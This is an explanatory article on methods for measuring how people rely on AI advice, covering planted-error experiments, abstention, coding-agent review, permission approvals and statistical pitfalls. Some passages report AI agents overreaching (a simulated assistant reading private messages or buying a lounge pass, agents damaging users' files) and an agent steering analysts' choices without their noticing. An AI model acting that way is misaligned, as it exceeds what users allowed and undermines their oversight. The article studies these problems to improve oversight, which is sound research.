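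A chatbot can influence people without giving any wrong advice. Suppose it suggests three diseases that could reasonably explain a patient's symptoms, but the patient has a fourth. A physician may carefully examine all three suggestions and never think of the fourth, even though there was no mistaken suggestion to accept or reject. To detect this influence, researchers need to compare how many physicians consider the fourth disease in a group that uses the chatbot and a group that works without it.

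People also ask chatbots about careers, relationships and creative work. Nobody can label the correct answer to a question such as whether someone should leave their job, whereas researchers had two sets of labels to choose from for the disputed knee X-rays.

### Measuring how much people adopt

Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring the degree of reliance instead of recording a single accept-or-reject decision. One measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a value from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

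Suppose the chatbot's 200-word letter gives a dose of 50 mg instead of 5 mg. One physician corrects the dose and changes nothing else. The edit distance between the draft and the final letter is 1/200, or 0.005, which looks like almost total reliance. Another physician rewrites 120 words in a more personal style but keeps the wrong dose, for a distance of 0.6. Edit distance makes the second physician seem much more independent, though only the first corrected the dose.

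*Semantic similarity* compares texts by meaning, so it is less sensitive to changes of style. It would still miss a difference in dose, because a letter with "5 mg" and one with "50 mg" have almost the same content.

Researchers also have to decide which texts to compare. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the person's own draft with the final version. This shows how much changed, but not whether the changes came from the chatbot. Comparing the chatbot's text with the final version shows how much of the chatbot's text remains, but someone who had already planned to write the same thing gets the same score as someone who copied it.

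*Component-level acceptance* is most similar to the older scores. Researchers split the reply into separate claims and check which ones the person kept. If the letter contains eight correct claims and two wrong ones, and the physician keeps seven of the correct claims and one of the wrong ones, the traditional over-reliance rate is 50% and the under-reliance rate is 12.5%.

These rates depend on how researchers divide the text. If one detail in "Take 50 mg twice a day with food" is wrong, the sentence may count as one wrong claim, or as one wrong claim and two right ones. Claims can depend on each other. A physician who accepts the diagnosis will usually accept the treatment that follows from it, so ten such claims provide much less evidence than ten separate scans. The count also excludes the chatbot's omissions.

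Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest measuring influence turn by turn, to see whether early suggestions shape later decisions. If a person adopts 90% of the suggestions in the first reply and 30% of those in the fifth, they may have become more cautious, or the first reply may have settled everything important. A more informative test would vary the first reply at random and measure how much of the difference remains in the final text.

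### Judging reliance by its outcome

When nobody can say which advice was right, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by the person's outcome. In their definitions, relying on the model counts as appropriate reliance if the person achieves the desired outcome and as over-reliance if they don't. Under-reliance means not relying on the model and failing, when relying on it was the only way to succeed.

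These definitions work without an answer key, but they classify failures with other causes as over-reliance. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot to write applications for the same job. Only one can get it, so the other 99 count as over-relying, however good their applications were. Someone whose sensible travel plan fails because of a storm also counts as over-relying. Conversely, a person who copies an invented statistic into a report counts as relying appropriately if the manager likes the report and nobody checks the figure.

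Unlike the definition of over-reliance, the definition of under-reliance depends on what would have happened if the person had acted differently. Adding the same condition to the definition of over-reliance would remove the worst cases. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the model and failing at something the person would have achieved without it.

Researchers can't observe what a chatbot user would have achieved alone, but they can use a comparison group to estimate roughly how many users would have succeeded. Suppose 60 of 100 people reach their goal with a chatbot, and 20 of 100 similar people do so without one. The original definition counts the 40 people who failed with the chatbot as cases of over-reliance. But only about 20 of the chatbot users would have succeeded alone, so relying on it kept at most about 20 people from reaching their goal, and perhaps nobody.

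Whether reliance is appropriate also depends on the goal it is judged against, which someone has to choose. A student who copies an essay from a chatbot has relied appropriately if the goal was to hand in an essay, but over-relied if the goal was to learn to write one. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend measuring well-being as well as goals. This makes sense for personal advice, but it adds another outcome that depends on many things besides reliance.

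### Planting errors in longer tasks

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving people open-ended tasks but controlling the errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did this with 77 people from two universities. Participants worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to give false information and defend it when challenged. They had 15 minutes for each of these tasks:

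- *Survival quiz*: They ranked 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot defended a wrong ranking. Over-reliance was how much worse people did with it than without it.
- *Article summary*: They summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot altered 11 facts, for instance by claiming that sneezing flushes out cells instead of particles. Over-reliance was the share of the 11 that ended up in the summary.
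- *Trip planning*: They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 20 false details to offer, such as wrong admission prices. Over-reliance was the share of the 20 that ended up in the plan.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers cut these records into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used machine learning to group similar stretches. They then looked for groups that came from people with especially high or low over-reliance. Of 154 groups, 54 passed their consistency tests, and 18 of those stood out for high or low over-reliance.

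The study describes five patterns in these groups. In the trip task, people with high over-reliance pasted text five or six times a minute, usually in whole paragraphs, and left it unedited. Those with low over-reliance pasted text one to three times and often revised it. In the trip and summary tasks, people with low over-reliance started by reading the instructions. In the quiz, people with high over-reliance went back to the chatbot for each item, while the others read its reply and then did the ranking themselves. In the summary task, people with high over-reliance scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while the others edited particular words and sentences.

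In the fifth pattern, nine people in the quiz paused, wrote a follow-up question and then accepted the wrong ranking. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". A researcher who counted follow-up questions as a sign of careful checking would have misjudged these people.

The link between pasting and over-reliance partly results from how over-reliance is scored. People who paste more of the chatbot's text will carry over more of its errors, even if they are no more trusting than others. A short summary also has room for fewer errors than a long one. In the trip task, the chatbot gave false details only when people asked about the relevant topics, so someone who never asked about museums couldn't get the museum prices wrong. If one person sees ten false details and keeps five, and another sees five and keeps them all, both score 25%. Dividing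 the number of false details each person kept by the number they saw would correct this.

Only one of the five patterns appeared in more than one task, so they may reflect particular tasks more than over-reliance in general. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that they might reduce the pay of anyone who did not take the experiment seriously. Copying may have been a reasonable way to finish within the 15-minute limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the effect of time pressure and consider their data too limited to build a model that predicts over-reliance. Their scores also leave out under-reliance, since they do not count how much of the chatbot's correct information participants rejected.

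### People who say "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on how AI advice affects this choice. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could always decline. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong. After the first experiment, participants saw stored wrong answers instead of live output from the model. In the last experiment (Study 4), the advice appeared automatically.

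In half the groups in the last three experiments, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Abstained, without AI | Abstained, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
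| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake in Study 3, people without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, and abstained on 32%. People with AI answered 11% correctly and 87% incorrectly, and abstained on 2%. The advice therefore led people to give wrong answers where they would otherwise have answered correctly or abstained. When money was at stake, people without AI would have lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions, and people with AI about 36 cents.

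The researchers measured confidence only in Study 2. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it when there was no money at stake, and 37.7 and 73.5 when there was. (The paper's abstract says that confidence nearly doubled, which fits only the second pair. In the first pair, it rose about two and a half times.)

Money made people ask for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and improved their accuracy when they had AI. It raised abstention a little in Studies 3 and 4, but abstention stayed far below the level without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on abstention, but found no evidence of this.

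The labels for reliance have no category for abstention, because they require each answer to be right or wrong. Suppose a trainee physician is unsure about a scan, sees wrong advice and accepts it. Under the appropriateness view, over-reliance occurs only when someone gives up a right answer, and this trainee had none. If researchers code "not sure" as wrong, the initial answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong, and the case looks like one in which the trainee had made the system's mistake before seeing the advice.

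Letting people answer "not sure" before and after the advice raises the number of combinations from eight to 18. Researchers then have to decide how good an abstention is. Referring a scan to a senior physician is better than missing a tumour and worse than a quick correct diagnosis, but how much worse depends on how busy the senior physician is.

Leaving out a "not sure" option can distort the usual scores. In the invented data set, the trainees switched to right advice in 36 of the 60 cases where they had first been wrong, for a RAIR of 60%. Suppose that in 30 of those 36 cases they had no real opinion and guessed because they had to answer. With a "not sure" option, those cases would have dropped out, leaving six switches in 30 cases, so the RAIR for opinions they actually held would be 20%. The 60% would mostly reflect trainees using the advice to fill gaps in their knowledge.

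Harm is easy to see when the advice is always wrong. If the advice had often been right, people might have abstained less because they had learned the answers. In this case, they answered more questions and got fewer right, so the advice hurt them.

Accepting the advice may still have been reasonable, because participants had no way of knowing that the tool was unreliable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that its unreliability rules out sensible delegation to a reliable tool as an explanation for the fall in abstention. But they also found that three leading models often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so people used to such models had some reason to expect good answers. The experiments also cannot measure discrimination, because hardly any of the advice was right. Testing a group that received mostly right answers would show whether people stop answering "I don't know" just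 as readily when the advice is right, which Marcoccia and colleagues name as an open question.

Their marking scheme also shows the problem with partly right advice. One question asked what vehicle a character drives. The correct answer was a blue Toyota Aygo, but the researchers also accepted "an old car". The model answered that it was an older Fiat 500. A participant who copied "Fiat 500" was wrong, but one who used the same advice to write "an old car" would presumably have been right.

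### Logs of everyday use

Companies that run AI tools have records of far more work than an experiment could collect. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 coding sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The people in such logs are doing work they care about, at their own pace. But the logs usually contain no ground truth and no record of what people would have done without the AI.

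Reliance is easiest to measure for code suggestions, because the programmer accepts each one with a keystroke. The simplest measure is the acceptance rate. According to Liu and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues found that it was a better predictor of how productive developers felt than other measures. The acceptance rate is therefore useful to a company that wants satisfied customers, but a programmer can feel productive while accepting faulty code.

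Acceptance is also not final, because many programmers insert a suggestion to look at it properly and then delete or rewrite it. Suppose a programmer accepts 30 of 100 suggestions and has removed or rewritten 12 of them an hour later. The acceptance rate is 30%, but only 18% of the suggestions are still in the code. The second figure is closer to a final decision, but it doesn't show whether the programmer was right to keep those 18, and some of the 12 may have been good code that the programmer no longer needed.

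Researchers can supplement usage logs with tests. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built Clover, a code-completion tool that records how students handle suggestions and sometimes interrupts them with an *attention check*. Students who accepted suggestions at a higher rate did worse on the checks, and those who spent longer on suggestions did better. The checks help researchers interpret the logs, but the result does not show that accepting suggestions makes people inattentive, because weaker students may both accept more suggestions and understand less.

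User ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites an analysis of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality, yet they rated the conversations favourably.

### Reliance drills in working systems

An organisation can test how its staff handle AI errors by planting some in the system they use every day. Hunter and colleagues, who proposed these "reliance drills", compare them to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees. Their procedure has five steps: decide what kind of mistake to plant, assess the risk, run the drill, check for harm, and correct any over-reliance.

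They illustrate it with doctors who use a language model to draft emails to patients. In about one email in 1,000, the model inserts a small but medically important mistake. A doctor who tries to send that email fails the drill. The system blocks the message, and the doctor learns about the mistake at once. If many doctors fail, the organisation might run a training course, redesign the process or, in extreme cases, stop using the tool.

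Planting errors this rarely keeps the work realistic but produces little data. A doctor who sends 50 such emails a day would face a drill about once every 20 working days, or 12 times a year. If the doctor missed three of the 12, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%. The results are therefore more useful for judging a whole department than one doctor, and disciplining anybody for a single failure would be unfair.

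Drills also test only for over-reliance. A doctor who distrusts the model and rewrites every email will pass every drill. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may push people towards under-reliance, and recommend explaining afterwards that the advice is neither worthless nor always right. Organisations could check for under-reliance by also recording how often staff reject good drafts.

The drills are ethically difficult because the organisation deliberately makes a working tool worse. Blocking the email protects the patient, but there is no such safeguard when a doctor acts immediately on a false diagnosis. Hunter and colleagues would let managers schedule drills away from emergencies, or let doctors suspend them. For nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment, which is safer but less realistic.

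Staff who know that the system sometimes deceives them may also become anxious or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Telling them in advance that drills take place, but not when, seems a reasonable compromise, although it will probably make them more careful than they would otherwise be. Hunter and colleagues present no results from actual drills, but they outline a trial to test whether drills reduce over-reliance without worsening overall performance. About 150 medical students would work without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills.

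### Checking the work of an agent

A *coding agent* plans a change to a program, edits the files and runs tests by itself, so the person reviews finished work instead of accepting suggestions one at a time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits beforehand, plan together with the agent, watch it work and review the result. A developer who barely looks at the finished code may already have confined the agent to files where it can do no damage, so scoring only the final review could misclassify a cautious developer as over-reliant.

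Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking *verification behaviour*, such as whether people click on sources or ask follow-up questions, and treating heavy reliance with little checking as a warning sign. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with a coding agent, shows why measuring the amount of checking is not enough. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

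In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants repaired the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 cases, so a count of checks would make nearly everyone look careful. But a check aimed at the task's requirements produced evidence of the defect in only 35 cases. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those cases and repaired it in 26. The other two of the 28 repairs did not follow this sequence.

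Confidence was no better a guide. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. People spent 10.8 minutes on average when they repaired the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, though part of that difference is the time the repair itself took. When they repaired it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading.

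Measured over-reliance also depended heavily on which defects the researchers had planted. People repaired one defect in 8% of cases and another in 75%. The order of the tasks may matter too. People repaired 12 of 24 defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

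### Approving actions instead of accepting answers

Many agents ask for permission before actions such as deleting a file or sending a message. The person then judges the action, often before seeing its result.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, and suggests that manual review can become habitual. Another Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this "approval fatigue". But a high approval rate is not by itself evidence of over-reliance. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and users who approved 97% would be rejecting at least 29 safe commands in every 1,000.

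Tests with planted dangerous commands measure reliance more clearly. According to Hyrax, a software blog that describes Anthropic's test, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic was promoting the classifier, so an independent test is desirable, but the decline over a session fits Anthropic's explanation that people stop paying attention.

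Some approvals involve little judgement. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the request for approval did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. A user who approves it has followed the agent, but lacked the information to make a better decision.

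*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

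People who decided on every action separately let through 94.1% of the necessary actions and blocked 59.6% of the others. In terms of signal detection, this gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.7, so they could tell the two kinds apart fairly well but leaned towards approval. (These values come from group averages, and the simulated agent overstepped far more often than a useful one would.)

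Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only 97 of the 245 actions that went beyond the task (40%). Most of the others got through because people approved them when asked, not because a rule allowed them. The comparison is not a pure experiment, because Yan later recruited extra people for this group alone.

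Whether these approvals were mistakes depends on the standard. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task did not call for it, but distinguishes this from whether the person would have wanted it. Thirty of the 34 people who decided on every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have found the call helpful. Without that action, their blocking rate rises from 60% to 68%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that people also care whether they can undo an action and find out afterwards what happened. Approving a doubtful change to a file with a backup is much less risky than approving a payment, even though both count as one approval.

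Counting approvals also fails to measure reliance when people stop giving them one by one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in an Anthropic study of its coding agent, new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users gave it more freedom but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. An experienced user who approves nothing individually but stops the agent at the right moment may be supervising it better than a beginner who clicks "approve" 50 times. To test this, researchers would have to record when people interrupted the agent and whether it was about to make a mistake.

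## Checking whether a result shows better reliance

Researchers test whether explanations, warnings and new screen layouts help people make better use of AI advice. When they report that a design improved reliance, they may mean that people got better at spotting the system's mistakes, that people accepted more advice from a system that was usually right, or only that people said they trusted the system more. A few checks are usually enough to distinguish these outcomes.

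### Better discrimination or more agreement

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs and technical details of each car, along with an overall verdict from an AI model, GPT-5.1. This verdict was right 75% of the time, according to three car experts. One group saw only the overall verdict. A second also saw the model's verdict based on the photographs alone and its verdict based on the technical details alone. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

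Accuracy was 61.8% in the group that saw only the overall verdict and 66.9% in the group that saw everything. In a yes-or-no task, the traditional share of appropriate reliance equals accuracy, so a paper could truthfully report that the fuller display improved appropriate reliance.

| Share of all decisions | Overall verdict only | All verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 50.8% | 58.0% |
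| Rejected right advice | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 10.9% | 8.9% |

People who saw everything accepted 77.4% of the right advice, compared with 67.8% in the other group. But they rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. Suppose the fuller display had simply made people 9.6 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. Accuracy would then have changed by:

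0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 9.6 = 4.8 points

The actual gain was 5.1 points, so more agreement explains nearly all of it.

The paper expresses this as a slope. For every point people gained in accepting right advice, they lost 0.88 points in rejecting wrong advice. If agreement had risen uniformly, they would have lost exactly one point. Accuracy still rose because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. At that ratio, it would have risen even if people had lost almost three points for each point they gained.

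In terms of signal detection, d′ was 0.31 with the overall verdict alone and 0.38 with everything, while c fell from −0.31 to −0.56. People became more willing to accept advice and hardly better at judging it. (They gave no initial judgement, so d′ here also reflects how well they could price cars themselves.)

The pattern is clearer for cars on which the two separate verdicts agreed. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement gave no information about whether the overall verdict was right. Showing the separate verdicts when they agreed still raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Accuracy on these cars rose by 3.8 points, although the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong advice shrank from 8.3 points to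 5. Showing the separate verdicts changed almost nothing when they disagreed.

Both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes, but participants may have treated agreement between them as confirmation from two independent sources.

The fuller display can still be useful. Anyone who accepted every verdict would have been right 75% of the time, more than any group achieved, so these participants did need to accept more advice. But if a company adopted the display to help staff catch the model's errors, they would catch fewer of them.

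Testing right and wrong advice separately can also falsely suggest better discrimination. The four groups differed significantly in how they treated right advice (p = 0.0008) but not in how they treated wrong advice (p = 0.22). This does not show that the designs helped people accept right advice without making them accept more wrong advice, because there were three times as many decisions with right advice, and a change of a given size is easier to detect in a larger sample. The relevant test is whether a design affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently. Neither the separate verdicts (p = 0.91) nor the explanations (p = 0.40) had detectably different effects on the two.

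*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports these tests and warns against reading the result as better discrimination, but its discussion still calls the effect of explanations "more targeted". The same caution applies to the hotel-review experiment, in which RSR did not fall significantly.

### Making people think first

A design can also look successful because it makes people accept less advice. *Cognitive forcing* means making people think before they accept a system's recommendation, for example by having them answer first or wait. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that used pictures of meals, cognitive forcing made people follow wrong advice less often but did not improve their overall accuracy. People must have rejected more correct advice, replaced wrong advice with other wrong answers, or both, and an over-reliance rate cannot show which.

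Suppose the hospital in the invented data set delays the advice by 30 seconds, which makes trainees more reluctant to accept any of it. They now switch to right advice in 27 of 60 cases instead of 36, and to wrong advice in 8 of 30 instead of 12. Their over-reliance, counted on the appropriateness view, falls by a third, which would look like a success if it were the only result reported. But d′ stays at about 0.5, and accuracy drops from 72% to 69.5% because the trainees avoid four mistakes but miss nine corrections.

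Later experiments give some evidence of such a drawback. The veterinary radiologists who answered first did slightly worse than the others when the advice was right, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* concluded that a trade-off between over-reliance and under-reliance may be hard to avoid.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found no loss in overall accuracy. In one condition, people first decided whether two photographs showed the same person, then saw the AI's advice in some cases. When advice appeared, they switched their answer 44% of the time. They were right in 93.2% of all cases, against 92.5% for the AI alone. Their accuracy was significantly higher than that of people without advice, but not significantly different from accuracy in the experiment's other advice condition. Two changes may cancel out in overall accuracy, and an AI that is right 92.5% of the time makes few mistakes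 for people to catch.

Hurdles therefore seem to make people more cautious, but there is much less evidence that they help people tell right advice from wrong. To support the second claim, a study has to report how people responded to both right and wrong advice, and preferably how much time the hurdle took.

### Behaviour or opinion

Some claims about reliance are based on questionnaires. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 industrial decision-makers answer questions about factory data with either a chatbot or a dashboard of charts. Participants then rated how willing they would be to rely on the tool for later decisions. The researchers call this "intended reliance" and state that it precedes behaviour and differs from it. Summarising the result as "people relied on the chatbot" would therefore be misleading.

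People's opinions of an adviser can differ from its effect on their decisions. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to make a decision about a donation after discussing it with a chatbot or another person, or without advice. Participants had an incentive to choose as they really wanted. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers. The chatbots also shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. But donation decisions did not differ between the three conditions. Advice could still have had some influence if it led some people to give more and others to give less, leaving the averages equal.

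The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* summarises a meta-analysis in which people's ratings were also more favourable to AI than their decisions were. People who only had to judge health plans rated AI-generated ones as highly as human ones. But when people had to decide whether to adopt a plan, they were more likely to do so if a human had recommended it.

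The gap can also go the other way. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. Each analyst used a coding agent to analyse a dataset and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options and, unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour.

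The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had assigned that option, so analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it about 50% of the time. We would expect an 86% match if the agent had settled 72% of these decisions and the analysts had made the other 28% independently. Yet more than half of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent, so anyone relying on interviews alone would have badly underestimated its influence.

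The trial does not show that the analysts over-relied, because neither option was wrong. They may also have found the agent's arguments persuasive instead of simply going along with them. But unlike most reliance scores, the method works for decisions without a right answer.

To find out whether people's opinions predict their behaviour, researchers need to measure both in the same people. Musso and Kappes (2023) did this in two investment experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. They asked participants which kind of adviser they preferred, then gave them AI or human advice over 32 or 26 rounds and measured how much they took it into account. Performance in the game affected participants' earnings, as Musso also notes in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, so ignoring good advice because they disliked the adviser could cost them money.

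Choosing an interface by user satisfaction can even lead to the wrong design. In the experiment with pictures of meals, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most.

### The choice of score, error rate and task

In the studies they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis counted seven positive effects of interventions on appropriate reliance, five negative effects, and six cases with no explicit effect. These counts don't establish that interventions help slightly more often than they harm. They add up to 18 for 22 studies, and a study could belong to more than one category, so at least four studies are missing. A tiny improvement also counts as much as a large one.

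The studies used different scores, which may explain some of the disagreement between the seven positive and five negative results. The review covered only peer-reviewed papers, so if journals prefer positive results, the true balance is less favourable.

Whether people rely too much on AI advice depends on the criterion. Figliè and colleagues list three that researchers use, and the trainees in the invented data set meet only one of them.

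| Reliance is excessive if | Trainees | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People accept more advice than is right | 77% accepted, 75% right | Excessive |
| People accept wrong advice more often than right advice | 60% against 83% | Not excessive |
| People give up right answers for wrong advice more often than they give up wrong answers for right advice | 40% against 60% | Not excessive |

Only people who are worse than chance at judging advice can meet the last two criteria. Someone who accepts all advice without checking it accepts 100% of both the right and the wrong advice, so their reliance would not be excessive under either criterion.

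With so many scores available, one of them may change by chance. If a design has no effect and researchers test eight unrelated scores at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 34% chance of at least one significant result. Reliance scores overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%. Readers can guard against this by checking whether the researchers named their main score before collecting data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* registered accuracy in advance as its main outcome and the breakdown into right and wrong advice as exploratory. Its evidence that explanations raised accuracy is still fragile. The effect was significant in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.025), but a two-sided 95% confidence interval just reaches no effect.

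The full display's effect on accuracy also depends on how often the system is right. If people kept accepting right and wrong advice at the rates seen in the used-car experiment, the display would raise accuracy only when the system was right more than about 47% of the time. With a system that was right 25% of the time, the display would lower accuracy by about four percentage points.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested both good and bad advice. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. If these effects were exactly 20 and 30 points, the chatbot would help on balance only if it promoted the better fund more than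 60% of the time. It would appear to improve decisions in an experiment with only good advice, but with equal amounts of good and bad advice it would lower the share choosing the better fund by about five points. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as belonging to a bank with a disclosed interest, so in this experiment the disclosure did not make people more selective.

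Results also depend on the task. Figliè and colleagues found that the chatbot reduced perceived mental effort and saved time on easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. They also cite several studies in which people over-relied on AI more when tasks were harder. A design that works on simple questions may therefore fail on the harder ones, where people most need help.

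Even the choice of examples within a task matters. Under the used-car experiment's statistical model, people would be right about 82% of the time on a car one standard deviation easier than average, and about 41% of the time on a car one standard deviation harder. Part of this gap arises because the advice was wrong for a quarter of the cars, but the gap is large enough that a different selection of cars could have produced noticeably different rates.

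### Too few cases

Participants often see only a few of the AI's mistakes, so their individual scores depend heavily on luck. Suppose everybody in a study has the same 40% chance of catching a piece of wrong advice, and each person sees four. About 13% will catch none, and 18% will catch at least three. A researcher might describe the first group as blindly trusting and the second as discerning, although both have the same ability.

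In reality, people do differ. Suppose their true rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the same people took two equally long tests, the correlation between their two scores would depend on how many mistakes each test contained:

| Pieces of wrong advice per person | Typical error from chance | Expected correlation between two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 points | 0.15 |
| 10 | 15 points | 0.30 |
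| 25 | 10 points | 0.52 |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.81 |

With four cases, a person's score barely predicts how they would score next time. Using so few cases also hides real relationships. If people's true rates had a correlation of 0.5 with their experience, for example, their measured scores would have a correlation of only about 0.19 with it, and a researcher could easily conclude that experience hardly matters.

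The used-car experiment has the same problem, even though each participant saw 16 cars. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 11.5 points. Chance alone would have produced about 12 if everyone had been equally good at the task, so ranking these participants by accuracy would mostly reflect luck.

Group averages are more stable than individual scores. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had 60 people per group, and each received about four pieces of wrong advice, which gives about 240 decisions on wrong advice per group. The share of wrong advice that people rejected was 8.3 percentage points lower with the full display. If the decisions are treated as independent, a rough 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a fall of 17 points to almost no change.

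Discrimination, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice, grew by about one point, from 11.5 to 12.8, but the interval for this change is even wider, running from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 11. The experiment is good evidence that the display made people accept more advice, but it does not rule out a modest improvement or decline in discrimination.

Detecting small changes takes many more cases than most studies have. Researchers would need about 1,530 decisions with wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of wrong advice that people reject. If each person makes four such decisions, that is about 380 people per group.

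A study can have many participants and still test only a few of the model's mistakes. The used-car experiment drew its listings from a pool of 64, and the model was wrong about 16 of them. If several of those 16 errors happened to be obvious, recruiting another thousand people would only measure the response to those errors more precisely. To generalise to new mistakes, researchers need to include more mistakes and account for differences between cases as well as between people in their analysis.

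A study that reports RAIR or RSR should also state how many usable cases each participant contributed and how many participants had none.

### What to report

Ideally, researchers publish a file with one row for each decision. Each row should give the participant's code, the case, the experimental condition, the position in the sequence, the initial judgement (if there was one), the advice, the final decision and the ground truth. The file should contain the actual answers, not only whether they were right. Others can then calculate every score for yes-or-no decisions, group the results by participant or by case, and estimate the uncertainty in the results.

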